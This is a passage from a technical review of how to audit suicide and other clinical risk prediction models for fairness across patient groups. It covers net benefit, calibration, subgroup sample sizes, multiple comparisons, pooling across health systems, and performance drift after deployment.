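t = H/(H + B)

If a correct flag does 49 times as much good as a false one does harm, t is 1/50, or 2%. Net benefit then counts the correct flags and subtracts the false ones at that exchange rate:

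net benefit = (correct flags)/N − t/(1 − t) × (false flags)/N

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a model is calibrated in each group, and B and H are the same in each group, then one threshold gives every group its highest net benefit. Moving a group away from that threshold to equalize error rates makes the group worse off. In the example above, raising Group B's sensitivity to Group A's level would mean flagging patients with a 1% risk. Every 100 such flags would catch one event and raise 99 false alarms. Since 49 false alarms do as much harm as one correct flag does good, the 99 would do about twice as much harm as the correct flag does good.

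A test of this argument outside psychiatry used models of cardiovascular risk that guide statin prescriptions. Training the models to equalize error rates or other measures across groups typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training with a suitable threshold.

One view is that calibration matters most, because a miscalibrated score puts some patients on the wrong side of the threshold. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening. When a model leaves out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients get one they could expect to leave them worse off. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, similarly holds that miscalibration is unfair whatever the base rates are. It adds that different thresholds may be justified if errors are worse for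 one group's members than for another's, but not just because base rates differ.

Ordinary net benefit has a flaw as a way to compare groups. If a health system treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the group with more illness suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, repair this with

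subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

where λ is the share of events that the treatment prevents among people who would otherwise have them. They applied it to a British model for referring people to a diabetes prevention program. With no program, the result was 9,801 per 10,000 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that used ethnicity raised both, to 9,808 and 9,435, and narrowed the gap by 48. Treating a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by making both groups worse off. An auditor who looked at nothing but the size of the gap would have approved of both policies.

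Nobody has established λ for a suicide flag. The trial Stumbo and colleagues describe, in more than 50 clinics, may eventually provide it. Until then, an auditor can calculate net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds, but can't say how many attempts a flag prevents in any group.

A 2026 study that judged fairness by outcomes has similar problems. When Anderson and colleagues removed race from their urinary infection calculator, the sensitivity gap fell from 44 to 14 percentage points, but the expected benefit did not change significantly. They conclude that fairer predictions do not always lead to fairer outcomes. Their data only weakly support this, although it is true in principle. The gap in expected benefit between Black and other children more than halved, from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with only 292 children in the test, they could easily have missed a real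 improvement. Their valuations are also doubtful. They count the harm of a missed infection as a second visit and some antibiotics, and leave out pain and lasting damage. They also had to remove the option of prescribing antibiotics without a test, because it always ranked highest under their valuations.

### The case for equal sensitivity

The best counterargument is that someone who is about to attempt suicide needs somebody to notice, and it doesn't help that person that a 2% score corresponds to a 2% risk in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the intuition behind equal error rates as the idea that people with similar future outcomes should get comparable treatment, whatever their group. If a model detects half of one group's events and an eighth of another's, the second group gets a worse service, regardless of the mix of patients.

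The technical side of the reply is harder to answer, because a model can easily be calibrated even when its data are bad. A developer could give every patient in Group B the group's average risk of 0.3%, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a 2% threshold would flag nobody. Calibration can't show that fuller records would have identified many of the group's high-risk patients. Comparing net benefit can show this, but only if someone builds the better model.

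The 2022 argument by Pfohl and colleagues also depends on the assumptions that records capture outcomes equally well in every group and that the health system can flag any number of patients. Both assumptions often fail in psychiatry. Missing outcomes distort sensitivity less than they distort PPV or calibration, provided that the records miss the same proportion of events in flagged and unflagged patients.

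Limited capacity changes the argument more. When case managers can call only a fixed number of people, the risk threshold for a call is higher than it would ideally be, and calling more people in one group means calling fewer in another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this problem using a lung cancer model, with enough capacity to scan only 3% of people. Across the efficient ways of allocating scans, net benefit varied by 4.2 per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth of people but by only 0.8 for the whole population, so favoring the most deprived group reduced overall net benefit only slightly. It is unknown whether this holds for psychiatric outreach, but a health system could run the same calculation.

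A sensitivity gap needs an explanation and, where possible, better data, but not every way of equalizing sensitivity is worthwhile. A health system could equalize the two groups in the example by raising Group A's threshold until the model caught only 13% of that group's events. The model would then miss 120 more events in Group A, and nobody in Group B would benefit.

### When a flag leads to an offer of help

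HealthPartners case managers telephone the members with the highest scores. For most patients, a false alarm means only an unneeded phone call, but a missed patient isn't offered help, so the audit should mainly measure sensitivity at the threshold in use. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same argument about models that predict hospital readmission, where flagged patients get extra follow-up care. They tested their audit method only on synthetic data, but this argument doesn't depend on those tests.

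A cheap offer also justifies a low threshold, which can shrink the gap in sensitivity by itself. If a call costs so little that the best threshold in the example is 0.5%, the model would also flag patients scored at 1% in both groups, and sensitivity would be 70% in Group A and 73% in Group B. The list would be much longer, with 9% of Group A and 19% of Group B on it. Calibration should be the second measure in such an audit, because it shows whether the model misses people in one group by scoring them too low.

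The intended use should be decided even before the model is chosen. Kitchen and colleagues compared several methods of identifying suicides among deaths from all causes. A random forest performed best when they weighted sensitivity ten times as heavily as PPV, but not when they favored PPV.

### When a flag can lead to coercion

When a flag can trigger a police welfare check or an evaluation for involuntary hospitalization, the people at risk of harm are mostly those who would never have had the event, so false alarms matter most. Chouldechova's analysis of criminal sentencing also applies here. It shows that among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the size of the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. In the first example above, if one flag in 100 led to a welfare check, police would visit 98 people in Group A and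 49 in Group B who were not going to have the event.

Before comparing groups, the auditor should look at the PPV in each one. A PPV of 2% is far too low to justify coercing anyone, and making it equal across groups would not change that.

If a model did meet that standard, the false positive rate would show which group is wrongly coerced more often, and PPV would show whether the health system acts on weaker evidence against one group. When base rates differ, both measures can be equal across groups only if sensitivity differs. The worst combination is a higher false positive rate and a lower PPV, because that group gets more false alarms on weaker evidence. Even where PPV is equal, an auditor should check the records before attributing a higher false positive rate to the base rate. If clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, for instance, those errors inflate the recorded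 base rate.

The harm of a false alarm may also differ between groups. If a police visit is more dangerous for Black patients, that is a reason to require stronger evidence before sending police, even if base rates were equal. Roy and colleagues make a related point about models that predict death in hospital. The intensity of end-of-life treatment already differs by race, so unequal false positive rates would add to an existing disparity.

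The same flag may lead to a few questions from a clinician for most patients, but to an ambulance or a locked ward for others. An audit therefore needs a record of what staff did after each flag, as well as the model's sensitivity and false positive rate. If staff respond more forcefully to flags for one group, its members will suffer more coercion even when the false positive rates are equal.

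## How is a subgroup analysis planned, and how many cases does it need?

An audit team plans a subgroup analysis by deciding in advance which groups to compare, how to measure a gap and what the health system will do about each possible finding. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gap the team wants to detect. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 60% from one of 40% takes about 97 events in each group. For suicide deaths, that means about 420,000 visits per group, and possibly several times more because the same people make many of the visits.

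### What goes into the plan

Here is a plan for an imaginary health system whose case managers telephone patients at high risk of a suicide attempt.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Case managers call flagged patients and offer help |
| Groups, and why | Each recorded racial and ethnic group, because other models have shown gaps; women and men within each; patients with few past visits, because thin records can lower scores |
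| Missing race | A separate group, plus a second analysis that fills in race from other sources |
| Measures | Sensitivity first, then calibration; everything else for description only |
| Threshold | The score at which the software now flags a patient |
| Smallest gap that matters | 10 percentage points of sensitivity |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals from resampling patients |
| Decisions | A written response to each possible result, including an inconclusive one |

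The intended use comes first because it determines the main measure, and with it the number of cases the audit needs.

An audit must use the same threshold as the clinic. Shortreed and colleagues set their cutoffs in the data they used to build their models, then applied them unchanged to the test data, because a health system has to choose a threshold before it sees its future patients. An auditor who recalculated the 95th percentile within each group would flag 5% of every group and could miss a gap that exists in practice.

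Deciding the smallest gap in sensitivity that matters takes judgment, and expressing the gap as a number of patients makes the decision easier. If 200 Hispanic patients attempt suicide each year, a 10-point gap means the model misses 20 more of them than it would at the other group's sensitivity.

Two sets of guidelines cover parts of such a plan. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers should describe known health inequalities, say whether they checked data and assessed outcomes in the same way across sociodemographic groups, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. They should also justify the sample size and explain how they handled missing data. But the checklist doesn't specify the groups or a minimum number of events, and it lets researchers state that they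 didn't prepare a protocol. Because it is a reporting guide, a team with only one Black case in its data could comply by disclosing that.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy. Its 18 questions for tests of an existing model include whether the data are representative, whether the sample is reasonably large, and whether researchers assessed predictors and outcomes similarly for everyone. None is directly about whether the model works equally well across groups. In psychiatry, the question about outcomes matters most, because officials more often classify Black people's deaths as undetermined.

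Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from imprecision, which comes from a small sample. More data reduces only imprecision. If a health system fails to record a quarter of one group's suicide attempts, an audit of ten million visits can still produce a very precise estimate that is wrong.

### How many events an audit needs

Only people who have the event count toward sensitivity, so a million visits with five suicides give an auditor five cases. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of events needed in each group:

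n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For sensitivities of 60% and 40%, the top of the fraction is 3.87 and the bottom is 0.04, so n is 97.

Shortreed and colleagues found that 0.023% of mental health specialty visits were followed by suicide death within 90 days and 0.65% by a suicide attempt. The next table uses these rates to convert numbers of events into numbers of visits.

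| Sensitivities to tell apart | Events per group | Visits per group, suicide death | Visits per group, suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 23 | 100,000 | 3,500 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 | 420,000 | 15,000 |
| 60% and 50% | 388 | 1.7 million | 60,000 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,534 | 6.7 million | 240,000 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of events needed. A very large comparison group reduces the number needed in the smaller group, but even if White patients have thousands of events, the smaller group still needs about 47 to distinguish 60% from 40%. For suicide death, that means roughly 205,000 visits.

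The test data in Coley's seven-system study included 48,025 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients. If 0.023% of visits precede a suicide, about 11 of these would. Even if the auditor knew that sensitivity for White patients was exactly 60%, 11 events would give 80% power to detect a difference only if the model's true sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was about 14% or lower.

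Using the overall event rate underestimates how many visits are needed for Black patients. At their rate in Coley's data, it would take 1.7 million visits to observe 97 events, more than the seven health systems recorded for Black patients in nearly nine years.

### Why repeated visits add less information

The formula assumes that the events are independent, but visits by the same person are not. Someone who makes four visits in the 90 days before a suicide has much the same record each time, so the model will probably flag all four or none. A rough correction is

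effective number of events = events / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of these visits per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers') to 1 (identical). In Coley's data, m was about 4.1. If ρ is 1, the 97 events must come from 97 different people, who would make about 400 such visits between them. The requirement for suicide deaths then rises from 420,000 visits per group to about 1.7 million.

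Two studies of the same seven health systems show the effect. In Coley's data, Black patients made 65 visits that preceded a suicide. Shortreed and colleagues used almost the same visits and set aside a random 30% of patients for testing, so their test data should have contained about 20 of the 65. The 0.002% rate they report for Black patients implies about 8. If visits were independent, a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the 65 visits came from about 16 people, it wouldn't be surprising.

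An auditor can allow for this by resampling patients instead of visits. A computer draws patients at random from the data, putting each one back after the draw, until the sample has as many patients as the original data. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The computer includes all of each drawn patient's visits and recalculates the gap. It repeats this several thousand times, and the range covering the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

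Shortreed and colleagues resampled visits because they wanted to represent variation among visits rather than among patients. Their intervals are therefore probably too narrow for judging how the models would perform on new patients.

Resampling doesn't give a reliable confidence interval when a group has very few cases. If a model missed all three people in a group who died by suicide, every resample that included any of them would give a sensitivity of 0%, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. An exact calculation gives 0% to 71%. Shortreed and colleagues sensibly gave no intervals for suicide deaths among American Indian and Alaska Native, Black, or Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The Massachusetts primary care data of Josselyn and colleagues included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so the exact interval for a sensitivity of 0% would be 0% to 97.5%.

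### Which groups to compare

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI published between 2020 and 2024. Many of the studies defined groups by more than one characteristic.

| Characteristic | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Sex | 67% |
| Race or ethnicity | 64% |
| Age | 36% |
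| Any clinical characteristic, such as a diagnosis | 14% |
| Region or nationality | 10% |
| Insurance | 8% |
| Income | 7% |
| Education | 7% |

Their list omits language, sexual orientation and gender identity. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation," so it probably missed studies that measured gaps without trying to fix them.

Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, none of them psychiatric. They asked whether any groups were more likely than others to be harmed. They identified 11 at-risk groups from the interviews, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness. A psychiatric audit team could ask the same question and might hear about patients who need an interpreter or who often move between health systems.

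Researchers often merge a group that has few cases with others, which can hide a model's failure in the smaller group. In Coley's data, Hispanic and Asian patients made 579 of the visits before a suicide, and Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 86. Suppose a model caught 62% of the visits by Hispanic and Asian patients but 10% of those by Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Its sensitivity for "non-White" patients would be 55%, only 7 points below a sensitivity of 62% for White patients.

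A merged category can also make a group impossible to audit. Haroz and colleagues note that the Vanderbilt suicide model's validation study put 2,080 of its 77,973 patients under "other race" and reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If the team has to merge groups, it should say so in the plan and publish the number of events in each original group, so that others can combine the counts with other data.

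Combined groups, such as Black women, cause the opposite problem. In this invented example, each of the four combined groups has 100 events.

| Sensitivity | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both find no gap even when a model misses 60% of the events among Black women. The Mass General Brigham suicide models showed that race and gender together can matter in real data. But each combined group needs its own 97 events. In the test data of Shortreed and colleagues, suicide followed 0.015% of women's specialty visits and 0.036% of men's, so an audit of Black women would need more visits than the 1.7 million estimated above for Black patients overall.

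### Patients with no recorded race

An audit that drops patients with no recorded race may drop the people the model serves worst. Shortreed and colleagues kept them as a separate group, which is the right default but doesn't show which racial groups they belong to. In Coley's data, patients with no recorded race had nearly five times as many visits before a suicide as Black patients. If a tenth of those visits were by Black patients, the number of Black cases would rise by about half, and the estimated sensitivity for Black patients could change substantially.

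For suicide deaths, an auditor could look up race on the death certificate. Sensitivity depends only on people who had the event, so the auditor wouldn't need to know the race of anyone who survived, though PPV and calibration would still require it. The drawback is that someone other than the patient reported the race on the certificate.

Another option when group labels are missing is to estimate race statistically from census data, a method Mahamadou and colleagues list. Wrong estimates mix the groups together and can obscure a gap between them, so the plan should add this as a second analysis rather than replace the first.

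### When an audit makes many comparisons

An audit that compares each of five groups with White patients on four measures makes 20 comparisons. If there are no real gaps and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeating the audit every month further raises the chance of a false alarm.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each group then needs about 185 events, instead of 97, to tell 60% from 40%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the m comparisons by P value, smallest first, and finds the last one whose P value is no more than 0.05 times its rank divided by m. That comparison and all those before it count as significant. If the comparisons are independent, no more than 5% of the significant findings will be false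 on average.

A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes harmful gaps easier to miss, so it suits a drug trial better than an audit. Choosing one main measure in advance carries less of that risk. It cuts the 20 comparisons to five, and the team can report the other measures without testing them.

### What "no significant gap" can mean

When an audit finds no significant gap between two groups, the model may work about equally well for both, missing outcomes may have hidden a gap, or the audit may have had too few cases to detect one. Roy and colleagues examined the problem of small groups in their KAISEN experiments, which used only synthetic data. They created 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as race and income. They measured the gap between groups as the difference in sensitivity or in the false positive rate, whichever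 was larger. They also calculated the smallest gap that an audit could reliably detect, given the number of events in the smallest group. The figures below are averages over the 16 diseases.

| Characteristic | Events in smallest group | Largest gap between groups | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 123 | 18.5 points | 16 points | 16 |
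| Race | 9 | 27 points | 60 points | 11 |
| Age | 30 | 11 points | 33 points | 0 |
| Sex | 149 | 3 points | 15 points | 0 |
| Race and insurance combined | 3 | 70 points | 102 points | Not tested |

The gap between racial groups was larger than the gap between food security groups, but it was significant for fewer diseases because one racial group had only about nine events. The gap between age groups was never significant, but this is not evidence that the model treated them equally, since the audit could reliably detect only a gap three times the observed size. For race and insurance combined, the smallest detectable gap exceeds 100 points, the largest gap possible.

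The 70-point gap for race and insurance is also unreliable. It is the largest of 91 pairwise differences among 14 groups, and chance can easily put sensitivity at 0% or 100% in a group with three events. Roy and colleagues did not test the combined groups for significance because they had not set a minimum group size in advance, and they make no claims about those groups. The detectable gaps are also only rough guides. Differences by race were significant in 11 diseases, with an average gap less than half the supposed detectable minimum, probably because the largest gap was often between bigger groups.

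Roy and colleagues estimate that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group. Their simulations gave 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so 80% power takes closer to 10,000. None of their 78 groups had as many as 8,000 patients, and the median had 308. Suicide is much rarer than the simulated diseases, which affected 17% to 38% of patients, so an audit of suicide predictions would need far more people.

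To show that a gap is too small to matter, an audit needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within the margin in the plan. If sensitivity is really 60% in both groups and the margin is 10 points, this takes about 500 events per group, five times as many as detecting a 20-point gap. The plan can set out what each kind of interval would lead to:

| 95% interval for the gap | What it means with a 10-point margin | Possible decision |
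|---|---|---|
| −4 to 7 points | Any gap is too small to matter | Use the model and keep monitoring it |
| 3 to 25 points | There is a gap, but it may be small | Look for the cause and collect more data |
| 12 to 30 points | The gap is large enough to matter | Pause the model and look for the cause |
| −12 to 28 points | The audit can't tell | Do not count this as a pass; seek data from other health systems |

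Coley advised in Psychiatric News pausing before introducing a model that fails an audit. That advice is clear when the audit finds a large gap. For suicide deaths in small groups, though, an inconclusive result is much more likely, and the health system may treat it as a pass unless the plan covers that outcome.

### Combining data and borrowing strength

Coley's test half had about 11 events among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so reaching 97 would take roughly nine datasets of that size. Health systems could pool their results without sharing patient records. To estimate sensitivity, each system would need to share only the number of events in each group and how many of those the model flagged. Counts of people would be better than counts of visits.

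Adding up the totals can mislead, as in this invented example:

| | White events caught | Black events caught |
|---|---|---|
| Health system 1 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Health system 2 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Neither health system has a gap, but the pooled figures show one of 24 points. This gap is a real disadvantage for Black patients, because most of them attend health system 2, where the model works badly. The remedy is to fix the model there for everyone. Auditors should therefore calculate the gap within each health system, then average the gaps, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Collins and colleagues also ask researchers who examine differences between hospitals to report how much performance varied.

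Borrowing strength is a statistical alternative for groups that stay small even after pooling. It moves each group's result toward the average of all groups:

estimate = w × group's own sensitivity + (1 − w) × average sensitivity

The weight w is close to 1 for a group with many events and close to 0 for a group with few. Suppose a model catches 2 of 11 events in one group, or 18%, while the average sensitivity is 60%. If the auditor assumes that true sensitivities typically differ from the average by about 10 points, w is 0.31 and the estimate becomes 47%, with an interval of about 31% to 63%. The exact interval from the group's data alone is 2% to 52%.

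The adjusted estimate will usually be closer to the truth if the groups really are similar. But the audit is meant to test whether they are, and in this example assuming similarity makes an alarming result look unremarkable. Borrowing strength helps keep small groups from topping a list of problems by chance, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model treats groups equally. The auditor should always publish the unadjusted counts alongside the adjusted estimate.

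### Searching for groups that nobody named

The analyses described so far require the team to know which groups to compare. Mahamadou and colleagues describe methods that need no group labels, including algorithms that look for hidden groups in the data. In one simple version, the team fits a decision tree to a risk model's misses and looks for branches with many of them. The team might find, for example, that the model misses most young men who have never filled a psychiatric prescription.

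A search like this makes many comparisons. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, taken up to three at a time, define 1,160 groups. If the model worked equally well for all of them and the groups were large enough to test, about 58 would still look significant at the 5% level. The team should therefore search the records of a random half of the patients, then use the other half to test only the few groups for which the model did worst. It must split the data by patient so that the same person's visits aren't used both to find a group and to test it.

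Pre-specified groups should remain the core of an audit because they allow a fair test with fewer events, and the team can choose groups with a known history of worse care. A search can add groups that the team overlooked, but it requires splitting the data, which roughly doubles the number of events needed. That is feasible for depression, and for suicide attempts in a large health system. Few health systems have enough suicide deaths to test even the pre-specified groups.

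## Do performance gaps change after a model is deployed?

Performance gaps can widen, narrow or reverse after a model goes into use. The most detailed evidence comes from surgery, where researchers followed three models for ten years and found that updating them closed some gaps but not others. The studies of surgery, hospital admission and diabetes described below did not test psychiatric models. Several suicide prediction models have kept their overall accuracy for years, but there is very little evidence on whether they stayed accurate for each racial group.

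### Three forms of fairness drift

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) defined fairness drift as performance that changes differently across groups of patients. Researchers already knew that models lose accuracy over time. Davis and her co-authors asked for ways to test whether gaps between groups also change, methods for updating a model when they do, and guidance on when to pause the model.

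The next table shows three forms that a change can take, using invented sensitivities.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Later, if both decline together | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Later, if Group B declines faster | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Later, if only Group A declines | 50% | 50% | None |

An auditor who tracked only the gap would miss the decline in Group A in the last row, and would also miss a decline in which both groups worsen together. The group that changes may also be one that nobody thought to track. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, built an algorithm that can identify a sub-population on its own and look for change within it.

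### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The models followed the design of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not use race as a predictor.

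The researchers tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged. For the other version, software monitored calibration across all patients and recalibrated the model with data from recent operations when calibration got worse. This is close to current practice, in which a health system maintains one model for everyone.

One of their main measures was accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly. For an event with base rate p,

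accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Pneumonia followed only 2.3% of operations, so the pneumonia model's accuracy depended almost entirely on its specificity. A fall in accuracy therefore mostly means more false alarms.

In 2013, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Over the next ten years, accuracy and specificity fell for both groups, but they fell faster for Black patients and the gap grew. Because the model was initially more accurate for Black patients, the gap presumably closed before widening in favor of White patients. Recalibration improved the model for both groups but did not close the new gap. Black patients had a growing excess of false alarms, but this is little evidence of whether the model also missed more of their pneumonia cases.

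The readmission model's overall performance shifted more than that of the other two models, but the gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable because the shift affected both groups about equally.

### What updating did to the gaps between women and men

All three models were more accurate for women than for men at the start, and without updating, these gaps widened.

| Model | Accuracy gap in 2013 | Recalibrations by 2023 | Effect of recalibration on the widening gap |
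|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | 2 | Slowed the widening |
| Readmission | 9.6 points | 6 | Kept the gap near its original size |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | 4 | No clear effect |

The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of women's events. In 2013, sensitivity was 14 points lower for women in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer of these events, so a model could classify most women correctly by flagging few of them.

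Without updating, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed while its accuracy gap widened. Calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, who had started with slightly better calibration. Recalibration helped men more than women, so the calibration gap ended up larger than it would have been without any updates. Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because men had about ten times as many operations as women. Recalibrating on everyone's data, like the original training, mostly fits the model to the largest group.

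Updating can also make a model miss more people. The original readmission model's sensitivity rose over the years, but recalibration reduced it to below its 2013 level, even as it restored accuracy and calibration. This probably happened because readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations. Recalibration would have lowered the predicted risks to match, leaving fewer patients above the fixed threshold of 8.8%. If a suicide model changed in the same way, its calibration would look better, but more of the patients who needed a call would not get one.

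These results are exploratory because the researchers tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. They compared only Black and White patients because the other racial groups were too small. Even with this much data, an average quarter included about 3,700 operations on women, and fewer than 40 of those women would have died within 30 days, which is far too few to track sensitivity closely from quarter to quarter.

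### When the base rate falls

The VA also uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to identify veterans at high risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed the score across 7.2 million veterans, using a threshold at the 90th percentile.

| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
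|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The AUC was stable throughout, but the false positive rate rose slightly, which amounts to 18,288 more veterans flagged in error. Most of the increase came during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift to the lower base rate and changes in the model's inputs. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that the biggest input changes were fewer in-person visits, more telehealth and fewer hospital admissions. But the base rate seems to explain most of the fall in PPV. If sensitivity and the false positive rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, the lower base rate alone would have reduced PPV to about 14.9%. The researchers also rebuilt the model without the inputs they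 suspected of causing the drift, and it drifted just as much.

Kolla and colleagues report their main results for veterans as a whole, so those results don't show whether any gap changed. They warn, however, that drift may be greater in minority groups. By the same arithmetic, a gap could open if the base rate fell by a third in one group, to 2.5%, and stayed at 3.8% in another. PPV would then fall to about 13% in the first group and stay at 18% in the second.

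### Retraining a diabetes model

Retraining goes further than recalibration because it refits the model on new data. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) examined retraining in a model for people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. They divided data on 496 people into batches by date and compared several ways of retraining the model after each batch. They did not compare racial groups. The table shows the average gap in sensitivity, in percentage points.

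| Groups compared | Never retrained | Retrained on latest batch only | Retrained on a random sample of past data | Retrained on all past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps than never retraining and raised the AUC from about 0.60 to 0.65. Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that retraining on only the latest batch consistently made gaps worse, but these averages don't support that conclusion for sex, where using only the latest batch gave the smallest gap of any approach.

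None of these differences is reliable. The data came from four datasets with six batches each, and batches averaged only about 21 people. The researchers also measured each gap as an absolute difference, which can't be negative, so chance variation in small groups makes the average gap look larger than it is.

Up to 7% of individual predictions changed from high risk to low risk, or the reverse, between versions of the model. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of people from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, but the sample was so small that this difference is only a handful of people. Bilionis and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall performance differed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. A health system that retrains a suicide risk model could therefore drop some patients from its call list and add others, even though their records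 and the model's AUC had hardly changed.

### What is known about psychiatric models over time

The overall performance of suicide risk models has held up well over time. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (Walker et al., 2021) retested the Mental Health Research Network's models on visits from 2014 to 2017. *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery* (Simon, Cruz et al., 2023) tested a self-harm model on 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019, while health systems were introducing suicide prevention programs. New models built for each year did no better than the old one.

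Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from a 2015 survey of American high school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score identifies students who reported an attempt in the past year, rather than predicting future attempts. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* reports a similar test in Catalonia, Spain.

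| Outcome | Original AUC or similar measure | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt after a specialty visit | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Suicide death after a specialty visit | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Self-harm, fatal or not | 0.851 | 0.840 to 0.849 |
| Students' reported suicide attempts | 0.859 | 0.852 to 0.860 |
| Change from depression to bipolar disorder | 0.747 | 0.741 |

These figures are for all patients or students combined. Only the result for suicide deaths got clearly worse, and Walker and colleagues suggest that the original model may have fitted the small number of deaths in its data too closely. Coley and colleagues found the largest racial gaps for this same outcome. The new data included 356 suicide deaths across both types of clinic. If the share of Black patients was the same as in Coley's data, about seven of those who died were Black, too few to show whether the gap had changed.

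Predicted probabilities didn't always stay accurate when the ranking of risk was stable. The students' score overestimated risk in three of the four later surveys, and in 2017 students reported only 83% as many attempts as it predicted. Ma and colleagues left race, sex and sexual identity out of the score and say their study can't assess how well the score is calibrated in each group.

The closest psychiatric evidence on racial gaps over time comes from the model for people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids. In *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, researchers built the model on data from Florida Medicaid patients from 2016 to 2018 and tested it again on patients from 2019 to 2021. Error rates were comparable between Black and White patients in both periods. Overall sensitivity was 65% each time, while PPV fell from 27% to 22% as recorded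 suicidal thoughts and behavior became less common.

This is reassuring, but the comparison could have missed a substantial change. If Black patients had these events at the average rate, about 53 had one in the first test and 119 in the second. With numbers this small, the gap in sensitivity could have changed by more than 15 percentage points without the change being statistically significant. Data from two periods also can't show how the gap changed from year to year.

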